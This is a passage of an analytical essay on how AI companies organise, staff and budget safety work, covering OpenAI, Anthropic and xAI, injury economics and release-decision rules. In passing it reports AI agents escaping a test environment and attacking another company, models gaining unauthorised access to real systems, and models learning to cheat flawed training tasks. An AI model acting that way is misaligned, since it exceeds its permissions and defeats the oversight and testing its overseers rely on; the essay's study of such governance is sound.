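In 2024, by contrast, Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had been disagreeing with its leadership. He also said that leaving was one of the hardest things he had ever done because of the urgent need to learn how to control much smarter systems, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*.

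His complaint carries weight because Superalignment had advantages that few safety teams have. One of OpenAI's co-founders helped to lead it, it had a public mandate, and the company had promised it a large share of computing power. If a team like that could not get what it needed, the problem was probably the leaders' priorities, which moving the staff to another department would not change. Merging safety with research might even make things worse. Separate leaders have to take their disputes to somebody more senior, but a single leader can settle them without the chief executive or board ever hearing about them.

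Chen and Leike disagree about why safety staff lose arguments. The merger should help if they lose because they arrive too late, but it makes them easier to overrule if they lose because the leaders prefer to launch. Both explanations could be true. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which mattered more, because fewer last-minute delays could mean that safety staff were fixing problems earlier or that they had stopped objecting. OpenAI could find out by recording the changes safety staff ask for during training and what happens to each request.

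David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned in October 2026, about three months after the merger. He worked in Safety Systems, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reported that he had overseen these reports for 12 launches of frontier (most capable) models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and he objected to its habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear.

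Robinson blamed the company's culture and overconfidence, which fits Leike's explanation better than Chen's. But he spent most of his three and a half years at OpenAI under the older structures, so his criticism applies to them at least as much as to the merger. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and had given responsibility for areas including biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

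An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point. Neither side disputes that OpenAI had divided the work by domain among senior staff.

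Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a team. Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. That sounds like one of the three domains OpenAI named, but the company didn't say who leads each one. Dividing the work by domain makes sense because a biologist and a security researcher need different tests and can seldom check each other's results.

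Risks that span domains are harder to assign. A model that broke into a data centre for computing power to improve itself would concern both the cybersecurity lead and the self-improvement lead, and each might see only half of the danger. According to OpenAI, Jain is the person who can combine their views. She also has the rest of Safety Systems to run, so a deputy who reads every domain's results for the same model would be useful.

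The structure OpenAI describes resembles the mixed arrangement, with specialists near the engineers and one safety leader above them. Whether it works that way depends on what reporting to Jain involves. If she sets the domain leads' priorities and writes their reviews, they have some protection when they object to a launch. If their research managers do both and Jain only receives updates, the leads are in much the same position as specialists in a product team.

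In October Madry returned to OpenAI, five months after leaving. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said he had asked Madry to work with him on the pace and implications of AI progress and how these should affect OpenAI's strategy. Madry wrote that AI had entered a different phase, in which solving its safety problems had to become a central priority. Neither man mentioned a formal title, according to Infobae. With the backing of the chief scientist and the chief executive, Madry may have more influence than he had as a team leader. But this influence depends on his relationships with them and can disappear when one of them leaves.

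### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic has combined a company-wide post with specialist teams. From October 2024 its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, was also its chief science officer. Like Glaese at OpenAI, he had both scientific ambitions and safety duties, but at a more senior level. Kaplan was a co-founder who dealt directly with the chief executive and the board, while Glaese reports through the chief research officer. Chen's worry about safety staff arriving late hardly applies to a chief science officer, but a conflict of interest could affect Kaplan as much as Glaese.

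Below that level, Anthropic has had a team called Safeguards Research. Its head, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The letter is too vague to be strong evidence against Anthropic's arrangement, and outsiders can't tell from a team's name who sets its priorities.

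xAI took a simpler approach. On February 11, 2026, just after two of its co-founders left, Elon Musk told staff that the company would have four core areas, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported. These were Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a software company that AI agents are supposed to run. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told them.

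None of the four areas is a safety department. xAI could still employ safety specialists within each area or outside all of them, but in a company built around products, they will tend to answer to product heads unless somebody arranges otherwise. One advantage is that the head of Imagine can't blame another department for a harmful video. The weakness is in handling harm that crosses areas. Sexualised images of real people, which had already caused an uproar over Grok, are a problem for both a chatbot and a video product, and the two product heads could set different limits. Musk's emphasis on speed would also make it harder for a specialist to ask her product head for a delay. However, a speech to staff is a poor guide to how a company works day to day, and founders often talk this way to motivate people.

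### Does a separate team make a difference?

The events of summer 2026 at OpenAI offer a rough test of whether a separate safety team protects a company better. In July, while Preparedness was still a dedicated team in its old form, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face. In August, after OpenAI had reportedly broken up the team and divided its work, it slowed its next model because of the model's cyber abilities. This is the reverse of what we would expect if a separate team were the main safeguard.

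Both events could have other explanations. Keeping agents inside a test environment may have been mainly a job for security engineers, in which case the attack is weak evidence about Preparedness. The August decision relied on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted long before it divided the team, so the old arrangement may deserve some of the credit. The Next Web noted that OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

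One company's experience over two months can show that a dedicated safety team is not enough to prevent a serious failure, and that a company can still hold back a model after dividing such a team. To learn which arrangement leads to fewer failures, someone would have to compare many companies with similar products, including those that got no press coverage because they had no incident.

OpenAI's reorganisations are also limited evidence of hostility to safety, because the company does the same to other work. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team and moved the research under Chen, having concluded that its general models could handle robotics without a separate structure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the heads of safety and ethics and the chief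 futurist among other departed executives, and quotes one unnamed source who described the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of weak leaders.

But joining a larger group may not suit safety staff as well as it suits robotics researchers. The robotics researchers and their new managers both want robots that work, so the researchers lose little by the move. Safety staff sometimes have to tell their managers that a model isn't ready, so it matters a good deal who manages them. Frequent changes also reduce trust. A tester who has worked with the same engineers for two years knows whom to call when a result looks strange, but she may have to rebuild those relationships after a reshuffle. The Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles at OpenAI had frustrated staff.

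A safety team is also less independent if its members can be fired for doing their work. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says the company told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property.

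At least one of them dealt with outsiders as part of the job. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni complained that people might now be dismissed for conduct the company had treated as normal a month earlier, so nobody knew what was allowed. They also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations about working with outside evaluators and remained committed to this work.

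Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right without knowing what information the three handled and which rules applied to it. A company needs to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher who leaks them should expect to lose her job. But a company could avoid much of this dispute by writing down in advance what safety staff may share, with whom, and who can approve an exception. It could also require the safety officer's written view before dismissing any of her staff, and send that view to a director if she objects. Requiring the board to approve every dismissal would be impractical, even on a small team.

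## Keeping safety staff and testing time in step with growth

Even a well-placed safety team with good protection against dismissal can fall behind if the company launches products faster than the team can test them. Growth makes this more likely, but it also brings in the money to prevent it.

### How growth affects safety work

After a funding round, a company usually hires engineers and salespeople first, since its investors expect more products and revenue. The engineers then produce more releases, and each one needs testing before launch and attention to complaints afterwards. The safety team's workload therefore grows even if the company hasn't decided to change anything about safety.

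Safety hiring tends to lag behind growth. Managers may not notice the need until reviews run late, and few people know how to test AI products for harm. If a specialist takes four months to find and three more to learn the product, the company gets little from her for seven months, and her colleagues lose time teaching her.

Funding rounds also create deadlines. Suppose a startup has enough cash to last until December and wants to show investors a successful launch in September. Testing comes last, so earlier delays shorten it. If the plan allowed five weeks for testing and the engineers finish three weeks late, the testers have only two weeks left.

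Employees' shares can add to the pressure. An engineer or tester whose shares are worth $200,000 at the last round's price gains another $200,000 on paper if the price doubles. Even an honest tester may then find it easier to decide that a borderline result is good enough. A rival's launch adds more pressure, because customers who switch may not come back. If every company expects the others to cut testing, each has a reason to cut its own, even if all of them would rather take longer.

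Growth can also improve safety. A company with new money can hire specialists, pay outside testers and buy more computing time. Once a team has built an automated test, it can run it on every later release for little extra money. A larger company also has more to lose from a bad accident. The founders of a $5 million company might close it and start another, but a $5 billion company has large customers and a planned stock-market listing to protect, and enough money to attract lawsuits.

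However, a higher valuation also makes a delay more expensive. The people deciding on a launch will bear the cost of a delay within weeks, but an accident may never happen, or may happen after they have sold their shares. Reasoning alone can't show which effect is larger.

### A staffing calculation

Suppose a company that sells AI assistants to clinics grows from 60 staff to 300. Its safety team doubles from 6 people to 12, while its releases increase from 4 a year to 20. Each person works 48 weeks a year.

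| | Before growth | After growth | To restore the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 60 | 300 | 300 |
| Safety staff | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Releases a year | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Safety person-weeks a year | 288 | 576 | 1,440 |
| Safety person-weeks per release | 72 | 28.8 | 72 |

The chief executive can truthfully tell the board that she has doubled the safety team, but the team's time for each release has fallen by 60%. To get back to 72 person-weeks per release, the company needs 30 safety staff (72 × 20 ÷ 48), 18 more than it has.

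The 28.8 figure is also too high for the year in which the company grows. If the six new people join at even intervals, the team averages nine people over that year, and each of 20 releases gets 21.6 person-weeks. Any time spent training the newcomers would reduce that further.

Safety staff as a share of all staff is a better measure than headcount here because it falls by 60%, from 10% to 4%, just as the time per release does. The two falls match only because staff and releases both grew fivefold. If most of the new employees were salespeople and the company still made four releases a year, the share would still fall to 4%, but the time per release would double to 144 person-weeks.

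Time per release can also mislead, because releases differ in size and some tests can be automated. If 16 of the 20 releases are small updates that need 8 person-weeks each and only four need the full 72, the total is 416 person-weeks, and a team of 12 has 160 to spare. If all 20 are large but automated tests have halved the work on each, the company needs 15 safety staff instead of 30. A director who hears that time per release has fallen should ask what kinds of release the company now makes and which tests it has automated before concluding that the products are less safe.

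Extra staff cannot fully make up for a shorter testing period. The company used to release every 12 weeks and now releases every 2.4 weeks. Some problems appear only after long use. For example, a patient might come to rely on the assistant over a month and stop calling her doctor. Thirty testers working for two weeks could easily miss that.

### Headcounts at xAI and OpenAI

The public figures on safety staff come mostly from former employees and count different things. Citing two sources, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. The count leaves out the safety teams at X, Musk's social network, and at least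 some of the senior leaders responsible for product safety and model behaviour. Three of those leaders announced in early December that they were leaving.

That month xAI built Grok's image editor into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok then produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of Grok generating any naked images of minors.

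The Post's reporting suggests that decisions by the company's leaders mattered at least as much as the size of the safety team. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce such images. xAI had also loosened its limits on sexual material while Musk pushed to make Grok more popular, and he championed a measure of how many seconds users spent talking to it. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship; if so, ten more safety staff might have changed little.

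Staffing and organisation probably still mattered somewhat. X's safety staff struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact, and a larger team would have been easier to find. xAI began recruiting more safety staff only after the scandal. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

The best-known figure for OpenAI's safety headcount comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained that August. The count covers people who studied the risks of much more capable future systems, not staff working on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. Some members of the disbanded Superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

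This is one critic's estimate, made four months after he left. If it is roughly right, resignations were a bigger problem than slow hiring. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. A company that loses staff this way has to replace them before its team can grow, and money may not help much if people are leaving because they think the company ignores their work.

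### OpenAI's computing pledge

Safety researchers also need computing power, because they test many of their ideas by training and running models. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI's 20% pledge applied only to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had later quadrupled, the pledged amount would have been just 5% of the new total. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute to the work, so it wasn't clear how much of the 20% belonged to the Superalignment team.

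The team never got close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to six sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). It had about 25 people by the end, and its computing time came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reset every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing time blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

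One of these sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Under the loosest reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months. A promise this vague is little help to a team leader arguing for chips in a quarterly budget meeting.

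Competition from products and internal politics are both plausible reasons for the shortage. Five of the sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. Another said the trouble had existed from the start. Several thought only Sutskever had enough influence to win the team its share. If so, the team's budget depended on his influence, and a written allocation might have stayed in place after he lost it.

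### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, including critics of the change, and one current tester called it "reckless".

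An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing weren't "very fair". The spokesperson also pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, but gave no testing times to compare with the reported ones.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, which warranted an unusually long test, and by 2025 OpenAI could reuse methods it had developed since. More testers or better automation could also fit the same work into fewer days. But the Financial Times' sources said the company was giving the tests fewer resources as well as less time, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, so it is less likely that extra staff made up for the shorter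 period. The summaries give competition from Google, Meta and xAI as the main reason for the hurry.

### Anthropic's reassignment of engineers

Anthropic's safety checks had fallen behind its growth by spring 2026, when it was producing practice tasks for training its models faster than it could check them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These tasks, which engineers call reinforcement learning environments, are scored automatically. If a flaw in a task lets the model score well without doing the work, the model can learn to cheat, and Anthropic has found that such flaws contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour later. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each one, and problems piled up faster than staff could fix them.

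In April Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using and returned those tasks to use only after fixing them. Some flawed tasks still got through, in part because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

From April, Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, though it didn't disclose this until August 31. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, so a company can move many of its engineers off product work even while its valuation is rising fast.

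This is Anthropic's account of its own conduct, given a month after it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It didn't say what share of its engineers the 150 represented, and much of the work involved protecting the company's systems rather than testing products for harm. It also concedes that the work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the disclosed break-ins happened. A large temporary effort can fix problems managers already know about but may do little about others.

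### What studies of workplace injuries suggest

We cannot know what would have happened if any of these companies had grown more slowly. Economists have better evidence on injuries at work, because many employers must record them and researchers can compare thousands of workplaces. Those studies address a similar question about how money and pressure affect spending on safety.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied listed American companies whose profits met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, a group more likely to have strained to hit the target. Their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), puts the injury rate at these companies about 12% higher than at others. Injuries were higher where the companies had cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and where employees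 produced more. This fits the idea that people skip precautions when they rush.

A startup has no analysts' forecasts to meet, but it may have promised investors a launch date or a revenue figure, and missing that could lower the price of its next round. Caskey and Ozel also found that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, since governments may refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. This suggests that pressure harms safety less when managers expect accidents to cost the company money. An AI company that sells to hospitals might have a similar incentive if its customers can leave after a serious failure.

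A shortage of cash also seems to make workplaces more dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injury records from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt relative to its assets was one standard deviation higher, its injury rate the next year was higher by about 5.6% of the average rate. They also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries tended to fall when companies had more cash and rise when they had less.

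Cohn and Wardlaw are cautious about claiming causation. They had no true experiment, and a simple correlation between cash and injuries disappeared when they compared each workplace only with itself over time. They also name fast growth as another possible explanation, since a growing company uses up cash while its new employees are inexperienced and its existing ones overworked. But the three events affected largely different companies and gave similar results, which would be a surprising coincidence if cash made no difference.

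Even so, a startup with billions in the bank may not be unusually safe. The best evidence for this comes from American metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world metal prices, which a single mine can hardly influence. A higher price gives a mine more cash but also makes each hour of production more valuable, so stopping for safety costs more.

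They express the two effects in a simple model. Let A be accidents, p the price of the metal, q the mine's output, T the time it spends on safety training, and E its safety equipment. The effect of a higher price on accidents is then

dA/dp = (∂A/∂q)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂T)(dT/dq)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂E)(dE/dp)

The first term is the extra accidents from producing more, and the second is the extra accidents from training less. The last term is negative because a mine with more money can buy better equipment. For an AI company, q could stand for releases, T for testing that delays a launch, and E for safety staff and tools that the company can buy.

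At the mines, the pressure to produce harmed safety more than the extra cash helped it. For each 1% rise in price, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, so a 20% rise would mean about 3% more if the relationship holds for changes of that size. Government inspectors also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price, including more that they judged negligent or deliberate. Longer hours and newer workers did not fully explain the increase in injuries.

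Charles and colleagues also studied the effect of extra cash separately from the pressure to produce more. They looked at companies that own several mines producing different metals. When the price of one mine's metal rose, the parent company could spend the extra cash at another mine, where production was no more valuable than before, and injuries at that other mine fell.

This case is the closest match to a startup that has plenty of cash and is under pressure to grow. A funding round gives the company money for safety, but a high valuation usually also means investors expect its next products to be very valuable, so each week of testing costs more. If AI companies behave like the mines, a bigger safety budget will help, but pressure to launch may cancel the benefit unless something also protects testing time.

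The comparison between mines and AI companies is loose. A mine pays for injuries to its own workers through insurance and wages, while an AI company may pay nothing for harm to a stranger, so the pressure could do more damage at an AI company. But software companies can automate many of their tests, while mines can't automate most safety training.

The evidence on how share-based pay affects safety is mixed. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* reports more safety and labour violations at companies whose chief executives had share-based pay that rewarded risk-taking. But O'Sullivan, Veeraraghavan and Zolotoy (2025) found that giving stock options to ordinary employees lowered injury rates, apparently because people stayed longer and cooperated more. The worry that shares will make testers careless may therefore be exaggerated, although the employees in that study were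 protecting themselves and their colleagues, whereas testers protect strangers.

Pressure from investors isn't always harmful. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injury rates fell at listed companies after they were taken over by private equity firms, which buy whole companies to sell them later. The drop was between 11% and 15%, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, which suggests that close outside scrutiny can improve safety even though analysts' forecasts add pressure.

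### Budgeting rules and how people can game them

The simplest rule, and one a board can easily check, is to keep safety staff at a fixed share of all staff, such as 10%. But managers can meet the target by relabelling lawyers and customer-support staff as safety staff, or by hiring the cheapest juniors. The company could prevent most of this by having the safety officer approve who counts as safety staff. Even if 10% of staff really do work on safety, that will be too few if releases grow faster than staff, so the rule suits a small company with a steady product better than one whose releases are speeding up.

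OpenAI's pledge shows that a rule on computing power should reserve a share of the company's current total, not its total on some past date. The rule should give that share to a named team every quarter, on hardware as good as everyone else's, and let the team use it without asking permission each time. Managers could still count product work toward the safety team's share, because some research, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes a model both safer and easier to sell. The safety officer should therefore decide which projects qualify, although she may sometimes be too strict.

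A company could instead guarantee a minimum amount of safety work for each major release, say 72 person-weeks. Product heads would then be tempted to call a major release minor, or to bundle five new features into one launch. People can disagree about how to classify a release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model, according to Obsolete. That may have been a reasonable judgement, but someone who wants to launch quickly shouldn't make it. Written criteria would help, such as treating any release as major if it reaches children or gives the product a new ability.

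A minimum testing period protects calendar time more directly. The company might require four weeks between the day testers receive a product and the day it launches. It could get around this rule by giving testers an early version and changing the product until launch day. To prevent this, the period should start when testers receive the version that customers will get, and restart after any substantial change. Urgent safety repairs need an exception, because the rule would otherwise keep a dangerous fault in use for four weeks.

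A cap on releases ties growth to safety capacity. At 72 person-weeks each, the clinic company's 12 safety staff can handle eight major releases a year. Every further release takes one and a half more people, so a product head who wants two more must fund three more safety staff. This gives her a reason to want a larger safety team, which few other rules do. But she may pressure reviewers to finish faster, or tired reviewers may approve things too readily, as some at Anthropic did with warnings about flawed training tasks. Internal audit, or an outside auditor at a small company, could recheck a random sample of finished reviews.

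The company can also plan for safety hiring when it raises money. If the growth plan it shows investors has 20 releases a year, it should also include the 18 extra safety staff. A company could easily evade such a plan by advertising for specialists indefinitely and blaming the job market while the posts stay empty. To prevent this, it could allow product hiring to continue only in proportion to the safety posts it has filled. That would be painful when specialists really are scarce, so the company might let outside testers cover the empty posts for up to six months.

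A company can also set public goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals in areas such as security and safeguards, and many of these goals need work from several departments. They focus attention on results instead of staff numbers, but a company can choose easy goals or quietly revise inconvenient ones. Temporary reassignments have a similar weakness, because product heads who want their engineers back will press for looser exit criteria. Someone else should decide when the criteria have been met.

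For a company with plenty of cash and a crowded launch calendar, I expect the cap on releases and the minimum testing period to help most, because the company is short of testing time rather than money.

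## How the decision to release is made and who can stop it

Even when a company protects its testing time, the results rarely settle whether to launch. Someone still has to weigh the measured risk against the launch date, and the people involved usually want different things. A written procedure establishes who decides, what evidence they use, and what happens when someone objects.

### A chatbot launch, step by step

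Suppose a company runs a chatbot that holds 2 million conversations a day. Its engineers have trained a new version that is warmer and more talkative. The safety team worries that the new version will encourage people to do dangerous things, such as stopping prescribed medicine because they feel fine.

The procedure starts months before launch, when the company sets the highest rate of harmful replies it will accept, here 1 in 1,000 conversations. The company also writes down examples of harmful replies, since two reviewers can read the same reply differently. It does both before anyone has seen a result, because a team that already knows its product's score can easily find reasons to set the limit just above it.

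Testers then run 5,000 conversations and find ten harmful replies. That rate is 0.2%, twice the limit, and would mean about 4,000 harmful replies a day across 2 million conversations. The estimate is rough because ten is a small count, and the 95% range runs from about 1,900 to 7,400 a day. A test of this size would find ten or more harmful replies only about 2.5% of the time if the true figure were 1,900, and ten or fewer about as rarely if it were 7,400.

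The head of product points out that the bottom of the range is within the limit of 2,000 a day. She is right, but if the true rate were exactly at the limit, the test would turn up ten or more harmful replies only about 3% of the time. A test ten times as large would settle most of the argument. If it found 100 harmful replies in 50,000 conversations, the range would narrow to roughly 3,300 to 4,900 a day.

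None of these ranges includes the error that comes from unrealistic tests. The real rate is probably lower if the testers mostly played vulnerable users, and probably higher if harm builds up over long conversations and the testers kept theirs short.

The safety officer now writes a recommendation of a page or two, with the results, the range, what she doesn't know and what she would do, which is to take three weeks to retrain the model. She should also compare the new version with the one users have now. If the current version gives 1,000 harmful replies a day, users would get about 21,000 during a three-week delay, compared with about 84,000 over the same period if the new version launched at once. The decider can weigh the roughly 63,000 harmful replies avoided against three weeks without the new version.

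The chief executive of this company then decides by a set date and writes down what evidence she had, what she chose and why. One named person makes the decision because, when a whole committee has to agree, a launch can go ahead without any member feeling responsible for it.

Anyone who took part and disagrees adds a paragraph to the record, which goes to the board with the decision. Over a few years, directors can use the record to judge the objectors as well as the chief executive. If the safety officer opposed eight launches and seven of them caused no trouble, she may be too cautious. But the other side in a lawsuit may obtain these documents, so executives may prefer spoken objections. The company can reduce this problem by asking every participant, including those who agree, for a paragraph on every major launch.

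The chief executive can also launch with conditions. She could give the new version to 1% of users for ten days, excluding anyone under 18. If the test was right, the model would produce about 40 harmful replies a day across 20,000 conversations. After ten days the company would have 200,000 real conversations to study, and users would have received about 400 harmful replies, compared with 40,000 in a full launch over the same period. A limited launch suits harms that are individually small and show up quickly. It would be a poor way to learn whether a model helps people build weapons, because one user in the 1% might be enough to cause a disaster.

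Before launching, the company also decides what would make it withdraw the new version. At the maximum acceptable rate, the 1% launch would produce an average of 20 harmful replies a day. Suppose the company switches back to the old version if there are 30 or more in one day. If the true average were 20, this rule would cause a false alarm on about 2% of days. If it were 40, the company would have about a 96% chance of switching back on the first day.

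That calculation assumes the monitoring catches every harmful reply. If it catches only half, the count will be around 20 and the company will rarely switch back, so the company also has to test the monitoring. An engineer on duty should be able to switch back without asking anyone, since running the old version for a few hours does little harm.

### Advice, escalation and veto

While the testers were working, the product team gave the new version to 50,000 users. These users came back 4% more often than other users and gave its replies higher ratings. Whoever decides on the launch has to weigh these results in its favor against the evidence against it, which is ten transcripts.

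However, the user trial measures which replies people like, while the safety test measures whether replies are harmful. A man who wants to stop taking his medicine may give five stars to a chatbot that agrees with him, so harmful replies can improve the ratings. A larger trial would only measure the same preference more precisely.

The next step depends on the safety officer's power. If she can only advise, the chief executive reads her recommendation and the trial results on the same afternoon and decides. The chief executive will probably launch, because she can show investors the 4% gain this quarter, while one harmful reply in 500 conversations sounds rare. The officer's objection goes into the record and may matter later, but it doesn't delay the launch. Limiting the officer to advice works well under a chief executive who takes it.

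Under an escalation rule, the officer can require the board to decide whether to launch, and the launch waits until it does. The chief executive must then explain to directors, who are not involved in the daily work, why 4,000 harmful replies a day are acceptable. She may prefer a three-week delay to that meeting, so the rule can delay a launch even if the officer never invokes it. If the meeting takes place, the directors may still side with her, since they also own shares and know the product mainly through her.

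When the officer escalates a launch to the board, the directors should receive the officer's own text, not a summary by the chief executive. They should have a deadline of perhaps five working days, and the launch should wait until they answer. Otherwise, a board that is hard to assemble could approve a launch by doing nothing. To keep routine launches away from the board, the company might allow escalation only for results above the threshold, which would include the new chatbot's.

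If the officer has a veto, she blocks the release and the engineers spend three weeks retraining the model. Users avoid about 63,000 harmful replies, and the company forgoes three weeks of the 4% gain. The delay looks worthwhile here, but she could also block the release if the test had found six harmful replies, one above the limit, and retraining took six months. Since safety officers tend to be too cautious, a veto will sometimes stop launches that should go ahead.

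The choice should depend on how bad a mistake would be and whether the company could undo it. Advice is enough for a small change that an engineer can reverse in minutes. Escalation seems best for the chatbot, because the harm is serious but both sides have legitimate arguments about the evidence. A veto makes sense for the few cases where one wrong launch could kill many people and withdrawing the product afterwards would not help. A company can use all three if it decides beforehand which rule applies to which launches.

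### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI mainly uses the advice rule for its most dangerous models. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The invented chatbot's bad medical advice would fall outside the framework, and OpenAI handles such harms under other policies. The 2025 version also removed persuasion, such as a model's use in political campaigns, because the risk did not fit this definition.

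The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High biological threshold, for example, if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

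Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests with warning scores chosen in advance. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by outside experts. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower limit on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

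If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It covers how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work, and what risk remains. The group then recommends launching, asks for more evidence, or proposes changes. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This preference is sensible when two measures work equally well, but a product team could cite it to oppose any measure that takes time.

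The chief executive or his delegate then decides, and can accept whatever risk remains. He also has a good deal of influence over the advice he gets. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles any disagreement among them. The leaders can also decide without the group, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

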